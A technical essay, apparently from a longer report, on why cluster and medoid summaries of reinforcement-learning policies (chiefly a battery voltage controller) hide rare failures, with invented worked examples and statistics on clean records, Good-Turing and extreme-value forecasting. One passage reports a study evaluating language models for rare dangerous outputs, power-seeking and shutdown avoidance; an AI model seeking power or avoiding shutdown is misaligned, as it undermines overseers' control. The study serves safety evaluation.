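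### Why elbow plots and silhouettes give no warning

Analysts often choose $k$ from an elbow plot, which shows the total error for each number of clusters. They look for the bend after which the curve flattens out. In the invented record the error is about 25,300 with one cluster, 1,074 with two and 692 with three. The bend at two could hardly be clearer. The failures account for 79 of the 1,074 that remain, and nothing in the curve separates that part from the ordinary scatter of the other 995 days. When a failure finally becomes a medoid, at the step from eight clusters to nine, the error falls by 25, or a thousandth of its starting value. Nobody would notice that on a chart. (The choice of $k$ in SBX rested partly on a rule of this type.)

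The average silhouette also favours two clusters. It is 0.88 for two and about 0.67 for the best three, which split the mild group into two halves that touch. Someone who suspected a problem could reveal the failures by putting mild days, sunny days and failures in separate clusters by hand, but the average would be about 0.81, still lower than for two clusters. The five failure days would get a perfect score of 1, but the average for the 395 sunny days would fall from 0.88 to 0.69 because the failures, at 14, would replace the mild group as their nearest neighbouring cluster.

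Part of the problem is that the usual silhouette averages over days, so large clusters dominate it. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) warns that this can hide poor separation in small clusters. *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (2024) recommends averaging within each cluster first and then across clusters when small groups matter, as in diagnostic reports on rare diseases. In the invented record, this version gives 0.88 for the two clusters and 0.86 for the three proposed by hand. The gap shrinks from 0.07 to 0.02, but the summary without the failures still scores higher. The correction can also favour solutions with a few tiny clusters of outliers and poor structure everywhere else, as *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) points out. Both versions can only score the groupings they are given, and k-means with three clusters never produces the one with the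 failures.

Cluster sizes are no better at revealing poorly represented points. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) compares two rules for reviving clusters during the search, COUNT and DISTANCE, and reports the average error of the 0.1% of points with the largest errors. On a data set of network traffic with 4,096 clusters, that error was 14,200 under COUNT and 2,480 under DISTANCE, while the inequality of cluster sizes was almost the same, at 1.75 and 1.76. Two clusterings can therefore look equally well balanced even though one has nearly six times the error on its most unusual points. On census data, however, the two rules differed by only about 3%.

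Energy system planners face the same problem when they use clustering to compress a year of demand and weather into a few typical days, which makes their optimisation models easier to solve. *The Pareto-Optimal Temporal Aggregation of Energy System Models* (2021) shows that eight typical days represented by centroids understate the peaks in demand, which often makes the planned system look cheaper than it would be. *Extreme events in time series aggregation* (2020) addresses this by adding extreme days to five representative days from k-means. According to *Clustering Methods Assessment for Investment in Zero Emission Neighborhoods Energy System* (2020), forcing two extreme days into the set matters most when the set is small and stops affecting the error after about eight days. But that error is averaged over the whole series, so it can't confirm that larger sets still represent the extremes.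 The fact that planners add extreme days by hand is perhaps better evidence, because it suggests that they don't expect clustering to find them.

### Why a few failures hardly move the medoid

Five failures in a cluster barely move its medoid towards them, so the example shown is hardly more worrying than it would be without them. On a single scale such as the solar surplus, the medoid under plain distance is the median, the day with as many days above it as below. Adding five days to the top of the 395 sunny ones moves the median up two or three places in the ranking, from 10.00 to about 10.02. The centroid moves a little more, to 10.05.

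The median depends only on which side of it each day lies, regardless of distance. If the five failures had a surplus of 140 instead of 14 and stayed in the same cluster, the medoid would still be at 10.02, while the centroid would jump to 11.6. Even a large minority of failures has little effect. If failures made up a tenth of the cluster, all on the sunny side, the medoid would move by 0.14 standard deviations, and if they made up a quarter, by 0.43. In the second case, an unremarkable success would represent a cluster in which one day in four ends in failure. A failure can't be the medoid until failures make up about half the cluster.

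A few unusual days have almost no effect on a medoid. Statisticians call this robustness, and it is usually a good reason to prefer medoids, since a faulty meter that reports an absurd voltage for an afternoon shouldn't change the picture of a typical day. But the medoid depends only on the distances between days, not on why a day is unusual. Five days of real voltage violations therefore have as little effect as five days of meter faults at the same distances, and the summary leaves out both.

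Methods that correct for group size also have trouble telling rare behaviour from noise. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes methods that give more weight to points in small clusters, and notes that this makes them sensitive to noise because outliers gain weight too. Only outside information can distinguish a rare failure from a bad measurement. For a voltage controller, that information is often available, since the record contains the voltages and the limits are known, but standard clustering doesn't use it.

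### A method that drops rare states openly

A medoid summary omits rare behaviour as a side effect of its clustering objective. In a related method from *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), this omission is a setting. The program takes a question such as "when will you tilt the antenna up?" and returns a list of conditions in words.

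The method converts each number in a recorded state into a level such as low, medium or high. For each action, it uses k-means and an elbow plot to cluster the states in which the policy took that action. In every cluster, it counts how often each combination of levels occurs. It keeps the most frequent combinations until they cover a chosen share of the cluster, called the inclusion threshold, and ignores the rest. The condition for that cluster consists of the features whose level is the same in every remaining combination.

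To check the explanations, Terra and colleagues turned them into rules and compared the rules' actions with those in the record. They used three standard test problems and a simulated mobile network in which the policy adjusts antenna tilt. If a state matched no condition, the rules used the nearest condition. The table gives some of their averages. F1 combines how often the rules are right when they predict an action with the share of the policy's uses of that action that they predict.

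| Inclusion threshold | States that match no condition | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 64.6% | 53.3 |
| 50% | 8.1% | 64.6% | 53.0 |
| 70% | 3.7% | 67.4% | 54.4 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 52.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 63.1% | 42.6 |

They chose 70%, where F1 is highest. They concluded from the sharp drop at 100% that infrequent states are most likely outliers and that concentrating on frequent ones is justified.

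The numbers support their choice if the aim is the best average score, but they are weaker evidence that the rare states are noise. A feature stays in a condition only if all the remaining combinations share it, so a single unusual state can remove "interference is low" from the description of a whole cluster. At 100% the conditions become vague, and the score would fall even if every rare state were real and important, because the format cannot add an exception without making the whole rule less specific. Going from 70% to 90% lowers F1 by 1.7 points but cuts the share of unmatched states by two thirds. Somebody worried about rare failures would probably accept that trade.

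Terra and colleagues also used the rules to control the system, a test that few evaluations of explanations include. In the antenna network, the best rules came close to the original policy, with a total reward of 10.88 against 11.08. In CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, rules that matched the recorded action 73% of the time earned on average only 17% of the highest reward. The rules also failed in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes can decide the outcome, and that the rules gave the wrong action in certain critical states. They don't report whether the threshold had removed those states. Including every state did not raise the average reward, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

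The advantage of this design over a medoid summary is that the analyst knows a cut took place, can change where it falls, and can list what it removed. A medoid summary doesn't include a list of what it leaves out. Terra and colleagues suggest inverting the clustering rules to look for anomalies.

### When a failure does get its own medoid

Clustering can give failures their own medoid if they are extreme or common enough. If the five failure days had a surplus of 19 instead of 14, they would lie 9 standard deviations from the sunny average. Giving them their own centre would then reduce the total squared distance by about 400, more than the 382 from splitting the mild days, so they would get a medoid even with only three clusters. If 60 days instead of five reached 14, they would also dominate a third cluster and supply its medoid. A summary is therefore likely to include failures that happen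 every Sunday, or rare ones that look very different from normal operation. The failures it is most likely to miss are both uncommon and fairly similar to normal operation, such as a sunny day that is slightly too sunny for the batteries.

The bias against rare conditions reverses when the number of centres is very large, though this is little help to someone who will look at only three. *Least Squares Quantization in PCM* (Lloyd, 1982) cites Panter and Dite's result that, for one-dimensional data and squared error, the density of centres becomes proportional to the cube root of the density of the data as the number of centres grows without limit. Where days are 1,000 times sparser, centres are only 10 times sparser, so the rare region has 100 times as many centres per recorded day.

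An analyst's own checks may also remove a medoid that represents a tiny cluster. *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025) proves that some k-means centres can fail to converge however much data there is, and that one extremely small cluster can be a sign that none of the clusters are meaningful. If some clusters are only moderately unbalanced, it recommends discarding them and trusting the others, and its mathematical remedy is a minimum cluster size. Both are sensible ways to get stable clusters, but an analyst who follows them will throw out a rare failure that was distinctive enough to get its own medoid, unless they first look at the days in the small cluster.

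## Can the features used for clustering hide a failure?

A summary can also miss a failure because of the features used to describe each day. In the invented record, the analyst used the midday solar surplus, which at least separated the failures at 14 from the sunny days at 10. If the analyst had used evening consumption instead, the five failures could have been scattered among the other 995 days, and then no number of clusters would have grouped them together.

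An analyst can cluster trajectories by observations, actions, latent vectors (the policy network's internal numbers), or outcomes such as the day's highest voltage. Two days can be nearly identical in one of these and very different in another.

The distance also weights every feature, even if the analyst never chose the weights. On the Slovenian network the permitted voltages span 23 volts and the commands span 2 units, so a plain Euclidean distance on both would mostly reflect differences in voltage. If the voltages are expressed as a fraction of the nominal value, they span only 0.1, and the commands dominate the distance.

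Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, show how much the choice of distance can matter. They described each X-ray by how its signal divides between coarse shapes and fine detail, ran k-medoids with three distances, and measured how much a disease classifier's performance varied between clusters. Correlation distance, which compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their overall level, best separated good performance from bad. Euclidean distance did only slightly better than random grouping. But correlation distance would be a bad choice for voltage control. Two days whose voltage curves have the same shape can have a correlation distance of zero even if one peaks at 1.03 times the nominal value and the other at 1.08, and only the second exceeds the limit.

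### A late response that looks timely

Dynamic time warping pairs the steps of one series with the steps of another. It keeps them in order but may pair one step with several, and it looks for the pairing with the smallest total difference. In this invented example, a solar surplus arrives at steps 2 and 3:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar surplus | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
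| Timely charging | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly weak charging | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late charging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When the series are compared step by step, the late response is at a distance of 16 from the timely one, and the weak response is at a distance of 2. Time warping pairs the first zero of the timely series with the first three zeros of the late one, then matches the fours and the remaining zeros. This reduces the late response's distance to 0 and leaves the weak one's at 2. But on the late day, the whole surplus flows into the network and raises the voltage, and the batteries then charge from the grid after the surplus has ended.

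An analyst can limit the stretching by letting steps pair only with steps at most one place away, which raises the distance of the late response to 8. Including the surplus works better, because the program must then stretch both curves together, and the distance returns to 16. But this can fail with latent vectors. If the policy charges late because its network registers the surplus late, the latent vectors may be a delayed copy of the timely ones, and time warping removes the delay again. It therefore matters whether time warping forms the clusters or only helps to choose their number, and the SBX papers disagree about this.

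### Two days that look alike to the policy

Latent vectors can hide a failure even without time warping. Suppose that a policy observes the midday surplus $s$ and the morning charge $b$ of the village's batteries, which hold 12 units in total. During training the batteries were nearly always close to empty in the morning, so the network learned to give $b$ almost no weight. Its latent vector is

$$h = (s + 0.01\,b,\;\; 0.5\,s - 0.01\,b)$$

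and the policy orders the batteries to charge by the first of these two numbers. If more than 3 units of surplus are left over, the voltage breaks its limit.

| Day | Surplus | Morning charge | Latent vector | Surplus left over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 2 | (10.02, 4.98) | 0 | within limits |
| Tuesday | 10 | 8 | (10.08, 4.92) | 6 | limit broken |
| Wednesday | 9 | 2 | (9.02, 4.48) | 0 | within limits |

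On Tuesday the batteries have room for only 4 units, but the policy gives almost the same order as on Monday. How similar the days look depends on the feature:

| Feature | Distance from Monday to Tuesday | Distance from Monday to Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent vectors | 0.08 | 1.12 |
| Commands | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Surplus left over | 6.00 | 0.00 |

In latent space, Monday's success is about 13 times as far from Wednesday's success as from Tuesday's failure. A clustering program would normally separate the two successes long before it separated Monday from Tuesday. Adding clusters eventually reveals a failure that is merely rare, but here neither more clusters nor more recordings would help much. Even if half of all sunny days were like Tuesday, the two kinds of sunny day would share a cluster, and which kind supplied the medoid would depend largely on luck.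 If the network ignored $b$ completely, or never received it, Monday and Tuesday would have identical latent vectors.

Latent clustering is still a reasonable guide to the policy's actions, because the commands depend only on the latent vector, so days with nearly the same vector get nearly the same commands. The outcome also depends on information the network has left out of that vector. Latent clusters can therefore reveal a policy that fails by doing something unusual, but they tend to hide one that fails by acting as usual when it should have acted differently.

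Using real trajectories gives some protection against hidden failures. When Tuesday's batteries are full, the voltage rises, which changes the inputs of a policy that observes voltages, as the one in SBX does. SBX's policy was also trained on a reward that includes voltage quality, so its latent vectors probably reflect a breach. But a half-hour breach changes only two of the 96 latent vectors in a day-long window, and the other 94 can easily dominate the distance.

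### What latent clusters have revealed about policies

The best evidence for latent features comes from Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*. They studied Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must often roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. They ran a trained policy from 100 starting states, recorded 64 latent numbers per step, compressed these to 13 and clustered pieces of the trajectories. This gave 42 clusters. Without the compression they got only 17, which often mixed several kinds of behaviour.

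The researchers found mistakes by examining two of the clusters. In one episode, the car accelerated towards the goal, then turned back before reaching it. Forcing a single different action at the start raised the reward from 17 to 22. In another episode, forcing the first three actions raised it from 37 to 41. So latent clustering can help find poor behaviour, at least when someone who knows the task examines dozens of clusters.

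A medoid alone might have missed these mistakes, because the car that turned back began in the same cluster as one that went straight to the goal, and a single example could have shown either. Remman and Lekkas had also spread the starting states evenly over the possible positions and speeds, so unusual situations made up far more of the data than they would in an ordinary record. Their clustering program initially labelled many pieces as noise, meaning that they fitted no cluster. Remman and Lekkas then assigned each piece to the nearest cluster, which made the results tidier but removed a possible sign of unusual behaviour.

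Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, found a failure inside a cluster of successes. In the game Ninja, one of their eight latent clusters contains the end of a successful run, when the agent moves to the right edge of the scene and touches a mushroom. In one episode, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time with no mushroom in sight, but every step stayed in that cluster, apparently because the network was responding to a wall on the right. Zhang and colleagues discovered the confusion by following the cluster labels through the episode, but a reader who saw only a typical member of the cluster would see the agent finish. Fifteen people rated how consistently each cluster shows the same skill, and their average rating for Ninja was 4.3 out of 5.

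Another option is to cluster on the features that the policy uses. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, give every state an attention map, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. A number near 0 means that replacing the feature with its value at the start of the episode hardly changes the policy's choice of action. They cluster states with similar maps and claim that the groups are faithful abstractions of the policy.

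To test this, they gave each cluster one action, the one that the policy favoured on average there, and let the clusters control the system. The table shows the average rewards in three of their five test problems:

| Features used for clustering | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw states | 44 | −500 | 2 |
| Latent vectors | 201 | −89 | 2 |
| Attention maps | 500 | −96 | 458 |
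| Original policy | 500 | −73 | 480 |

Latent vectors captured the policy's actions much better than raw states did, and attention maps did well throughout. In Flappy Bird, where the policy flaps only occasionally, every method except attention maps scored exactly 2.10. The identical scores would make sense if no cluster had flapping as its favoured action, so that the bird fell without flapping. Averaging within clusters would then have erased a rare action that the whole game depends on.

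The test supports the claim that attention clusters reproduce the policy's actions, but not that they separate successes from failures. Monday and Tuesday would still share a cluster, because the policy ignores the battery charge on both. But unlike a medoid, the attention map would show a value near zero for battery charge, and an engineer who saw that might well ask what happens when the batteries start the day half full.

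Behaviour and results can also be clustered together. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues did this for whole policies rather than episodes in *Navigating Trade-offs* (2024). They described each policy's behaviour by the five states in which its choice of action mattered most, and its results by its average reward on several objectives. In a highway-driving simulation with 12 policies, k-medoids clustering on behaviour and on results gave groupings that mostly agreed little more than expected by chance. One group of three fast policies had similar results, but one of them kept a much longer distance from the car ahead.

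Their alternative searches for groupings that are compact in both respects and offers a range of compromises. On a combined score across four test problems, it clearly beat k-medoids once (2.45 against 1.75), and the other three results were close. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which optimises that score directly, while k-medoids uses one set of features at a time. The disagreement between the two k-medoids groupings matters more for scenario summaries. It suggests that clusters based only on behaviour can't be relied on to also sort the results, though 12 policies are a small sample.

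### How often does clustering find a known group of failures?

Nobody seems to have measured how often clustering a policy's episodes recovers a known group of failures, though researchers have measured this for image classifiers. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subgroups in the data that may affect a model's performance. One classifier for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain (the usual treatment), and 0.77 for those without one, who are in far more danger. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected the safer group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes such failures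 as a current problem, partly because developers' labels often don't match the groups that matter.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then ran k-means on the classifier's latent features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the first and 84% of the second, so clustering had largely separated the hidden groups. It barely separated the hidden groups in X-rays of bones and joints, where metal hardware appeared in 29% and 26% of the two clusters, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. The method probably worked better for the lung classifier because it had learned to use the drain as a clue, so its latent features had to represent it.

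A much larger test supports this explanation. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test cases, each with a data set, a model and at least one known group on which the model does badly. Their method, also called Domino, clusters images or signals using their content, the correct answers and the model's predictions. It identified the known group in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

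They also tried different features with the same clustering method. On everyday photographs, features from separate, general-purpose networks beat the classifier's own latent features by nearly 15 percentage points, though the gap was much smaller where the classifier relied on a misleading clue. On medical images, the classifier's own features did worst for rare groups and wrongly labelled ones, but were competitive where it relied on a misleading clue. This fits the battery example, where latent features preserve the information the model uses but can lose other information.

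Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, included plain k-means in a newer comparison on four image data sets, with the number of clusters chosen by silhouette. For each known group of failures they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the group:

| Method | What it uses | Typical members in the known group |
|---|---|---|
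| K-means | Latent features only | 5–21% |
| Domino | General-purpose features, correct answers and predictions | 41–86% |
| CB-SLICE | Named concepts predicted by the model, for misclassified images only | 78–100% |

This measure suits medoids well because a medoid is one of a cluster's most typical members. With k-means, even the best-matching cluster would usually have had an ordinary image at its centre. Domino and CB-SLICE both had information about errors, and CB-SLICE also benefited from leaving out every image that the model got right. GEORGE, an older method that clusters each class of images separately on compressed latent features, beat k-means on all four data sets without any information about errors, so other things help too. But when Eyuboglu and colleagues gave Domino and GEORGE the same features, the most typical members of Domino's clusters belonged to the known group about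 twice as often, at least for rare and wrongly labelled groups in photographs.

These rates need some caution. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers usually report how pure the top examples are, because the share of a failure group that a method recovers depends heavily on how they match groups that split or merge. *HiBug2* (2025) adds that there is no standard evaluation and no true list of failure groups in real data. A cluster's name also doesn't show how well the model performs on it. According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a description can fit most images in a group without the model doing badly on all images of that kind, and different people form different hypotheses from the same group. Likewise, "sunny day" can be an accurate name for a cluster in which the policy does not always succeed.

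The advantage of using information about errors probably carries over to policies, but the percentages don't. Domino's rare groups made up 1–10% of their class, which makes them far more common than many failures worth worrying about, and every test case contained a failure that somebody had already identified. On the other hand, a policy's failure can give clustering more evidence, because a bad command can alter everything the policy observes afterwards, while a photograph doesn't change after a classifier mislabels it.

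For a voltage controller, the record already contains that information. Adding the leftover surplus to the latent vectors would increase the distance between Monday and Tuesday from 0.08 to 6, while Monday and Wednesday would stay 1.12 apart. In a full-sized window, the extra number would need a large weight because 96 latent vectors of 64 numbers each already contain 6,144 numbers. The failures would still have to be common or extreme enough to get their own medoid. Comparing outcomes within each finished cluster avoids both problems.

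## What does a record without failures prove?

Every method so far uses only recorded days. If the policy never failed during the recording, no choice of features or number of clusters can make a failure a medoid, and the summary will show a policy that always succeeds. How much this should reassure an operator depends mainly on the length of the record.

Suppose that a condition occurs on a share $p$ of days and that the days are independent of one another. Each day misses the condition with probability $1-p$, so the chance that a record of $N$ days contains no example is

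$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^N$$

A condition that occurs on average once in 1,000 days has a $0.999^{730} \approx 48\%$ chance of being absent from a two-year record, which would leave no example to cluster. A 95% chance of recording at least one example requires about 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The failures in the invented record are five times as common, at 0.5% of days. The chance of recording none of them is only 2.6% over two years, but 40% over half a year.

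An analyst with a clean record faces the reverse problem, which is how common failures could be without having shown up yet. The usual answer is the failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 730 days without a failure, it gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.41%, or 1.5 failure days a year, though the true rate may well be zero. The bound applies to all kinds of failure combined. To show that the policy fails on less than one day a year, an operator needs about 1,095 days without a failure, or three years. Showing that it fails on less than one day in ten years takes 30 years.

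### Windows are not independent days

Neighbouring windows in the SBX clustering overlap almost entirely, so if one contains no failure, the next almost certainly contains none either. Cutting the same day into more windows doesn't add any new weather to the record. It would therefore be a serious mistake to apply the rule of three to all 17,436 windows, which would give a bound of 0.017%, or one failure day in about 16 years.

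In *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning*, Dobravec and Žabkar describe two years of measurements, or about 730 days, but they don't state the number of separate days. The bounds below show what the record could prove if it contained no failures.

| What the analyst counts | N | Upper bound on failure days | Failure days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping windows (wrong) | 17,436 | 0.017% | 0.06 |
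| All days in two years | 730 | 0.41% | 1.5 |
| Days, if each supplied 96 windows | 182 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Three-day spells in two years | 243 | 1.2% | 4.5 |

The last row is there because separate days aren't fully independent either. Sunny weather often lasts for several days, so failures caused by strong sun will tend to arrive in runs. If a typical run lasts three days, a clean record limits the number of runs, and each run that it fails to rule out brings three failure days. Some failures may even depend on a whole season, such as an exceptionally bright summer. Two years contain two summers, and two clean summers only show that fewer than 78% of summers are bad. (With so few observations the shortcut $3/N$ breaks down, and the bound comes from the exact formula.)

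Simulation doesn't remove this limit. If an analyst ran the Slovenian policy for a million episodes that all replayed the same 730 days of consumption and sunshine, the weather sample would be no larger than before. The policy would also probably do better on the days used to train it than on new ones. Training took 1,500 episodes, so if they all came from the same two years, the policy was trained on each day about twice.

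### How much of the future will be new?

The rule of three counts failures. A related method estimates how often the network will produce a type of day that the record lacks, whether or not the policy copes with it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{\phi_1}{N}$$

where $\phi_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once in the record. The reason it works is easiest to see by leaving out one day at a time, as Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain. Take a day out of the record, treat it as tomorrow, and check whether the remaining days include one of its type. They don't if the day is the only one of its type. The share of days for which this happens is $\phi_1/N$, and for independent days it is a nearly unbiased estimate of the chance that the next day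 will be new.

In an invented example, an engineer sorts 730 days into types by season, cloud cover, evening consumption and the morning charge of the batteries:

| How often a type occurs | Types | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 22 | 22 |
| Twice | 9 | 18 |
| 3 to 10 times | 15 | 90 |
| More than 10 times | 14 | 600 |

The estimate is $22/730 \approx 3\%$, so about 11 days in the coming year should belong to a type that the record doesn't contain. The policy won't necessarily fail on those days. If the 730 recorded days are free of failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5 failure days a year, so the policy should cope with most of the new days. We can't tell from these numbers which ones it would fail on.

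The result depends on how the engineer defines a type. If the definition is so fine that no two days match, the estimate is 100%. If the engineer uses SBX's three scenarios as types, each occurs thousands of times and the estimate is zero. But k-means puts every day into one of the existing clusters, so a new type of day can never appear. The types have to come from features that the engineer thinks could affect the outcome. The estimate also applies only to the setting of the record, because a changed network can produce any number of new types of day.

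Good–Turing fails badly when successive observations resemble each other. Pananjady and colleagues prove this for a process that tends to stay in its current state. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely conditions, and at each step the network keeps its current condition with probability 90% and otherwise switches to a random one. A record of 1,000 steps then contains about 100 conditions, so 99.9% of the possible conditions are missing from it. But a condition occurs exactly once only if the network switches immediately before and after it, which happens at about 1% of steps. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore about 1% instead of 99.9%. Overlapping windows have the same effect, because each unusual day fills dozens of them, so hardly any type occurs only once.

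Pananjady and colleagues propose leaving out each observation's neighbours as well, then checking whether its type occurs anywhere else. In the example with 100,000 conditions, leaving out 50 steps on either side raises the estimate to about 99%. They prove that the mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $T_{\text{mix}}/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $T_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. If a process changes slowly, even a long record of it can therefore be as uninformative as a short record of a faster process.

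The correction can matter for daily data too. If six of the nine types that occur twice did so only on consecutive days, their 12 days also count as new, and the estimate rises to $34/730 \approx 4.7\%$, or 17 days a year.

### Miles without a crash

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, whose failures are much rarer. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. In the simplest case, which is the rule of three, if human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, self-driving cars must drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

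Measuring a death rate takes much longer than bounding it. The relative uncertainty in a count of $n$ random events is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take nearly 10 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock estimate that hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, are needed, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. They conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

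A researcher who had worked on the problem objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Carmakers take precautions, so the sensible question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence people already had. The post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe run depends heavily on confidence before it.

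For example, suppose that a voltage-control policy either never fails or fails on one day in 1,000, and that two engineers see the same 730 days without a failure. The first was 90% sure beforehand that the policy never fails, and Bayes' rule raises this to 95%. The second was 50% sure and ends up 67% sure. Neither probability rises far, because a policy with the flaw would produce the same record 48% of the time. Most of the first engineer's confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a calculation of the batteries' capacity or hard limits on the policy's commands.

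### When is a catalogue of scenarios complete?

Safety engineers also test cars against catalogues of traffic scenarios, which raises a question similar to the one about medoids. Collecting field data is slow and expensive, and in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) ask how a project can determine when it has collected enough to cover the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is supposed to work.

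*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes two gaps: the driving data may not cover the operational design domain, and the scenarios may not cover the driving data. A medoid summary can have either gap. Distances to the nearest medoid can measure how well the summary covers the record, but not how well the record covers what the network might do.

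The same work distinguishes coverage from completeness, which it defines as having no missing values. A traffic record might cover every kind of road but leave out some of the other vehicles' movements. Similarly, a voltage-control record might include plenty of sunny days but no measurement of the batteries' morning charge. An analyst could then see that some sunny days went wrong without knowing why.

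According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a catalogue must cover the whole operational design domain, including low-probability scenarios. The paper proposes pooling data to address the shortage. The European SUNRISE project does this by connecting separate scenario databases through a common interface, so users can search them as one.

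Pooling data would also help electricity companies, up to a point. Ten networks with two years of data each would supply 7,300 days, and if those days were independent, the chance of missing a one-in-1,000 condition would fall from 48% to 0.07%. But ten villages in the same valley have the same sunny days, so their data are not independent. Pooling would help much more if the networks were far enough apart to have different weather, although they would then probably differ in other ways too.

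### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three counts every success equally. With a voltage limit of 1.05, a day when the voltage peaked at 1.049 counts the same as a day when it never passed 1.01, even though the first was nearly a failure. If the record includes such near misses, an analyst can use them to estimate how often the policy will fail.

Suppose the highest voltage reached 1.03 on 73 of 730 days and 1.04 on seven. Each additional 0.01 is reached on about a tenth as many days, so if the trend continues, the voltage should reach 1.05 about once in 1,000 days. This gives the analyst an estimated failure rate without an observed failure. There is still no failure day to show a reader, but the summary could at least state the estimate.

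Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this idea on a large scale. A developer may try a language model on a thousand queries before release, while users will send it billions, so behaviour that never appeared in testing can appear in use. Even a query that usually gets a harmless answer may get a harmful one occasionally. The researchers measure this chance, $p_i$, for every test query $i$ and convert it to a score that rises with it:

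$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$$

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi + b$$

where $1/n$ is the share of queries that score at least $\psi$. Extending the line to a larger $n$ predicts the score of the worst query among, say, 90,000. The straight line rests on extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. They also assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the test set is large enough for its top ten to belong to the extreme tail.

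In their main experiment, they asked language models from 2024 for dangerous chemical and biological information, and used the results of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, so using only the extreme scores is an improvement. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

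The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so in many of these cases the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny. Still, a single forecast of this kind is weak support for a safety claim.

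Forecasts also got worse when the test had revealed no problem. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model different instructions and multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average absolute error in the predicted probability was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 when no test instruction had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They did not test what happens when the queries change, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale.

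For a voltage controller, the greatest danger is a failure that doesn't follow the trend in the other days. If we leave out the five failure days in the invented record, the surplus exceeds 12 on about nine days and 12.8 on about one, so each increase of 0.8 makes a day nine times rarer. If that trend continued, a surplus of 14, one and a half steps further out, would be 27 times rarer again, or about once in 27,000 days. In the full record it occurs once in 200 days. The forecast is too low by a factor of more than 100 because the failure days form a separate group, and the other sunny days contain no trace of whatever causes them.

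The voltages would be no more informative, because they start to climb only once the batteries are full, so a record in which the batteries never filled would contain no near misses to extrapolate from.

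## Does a summary hold in conditions the policy has never met?

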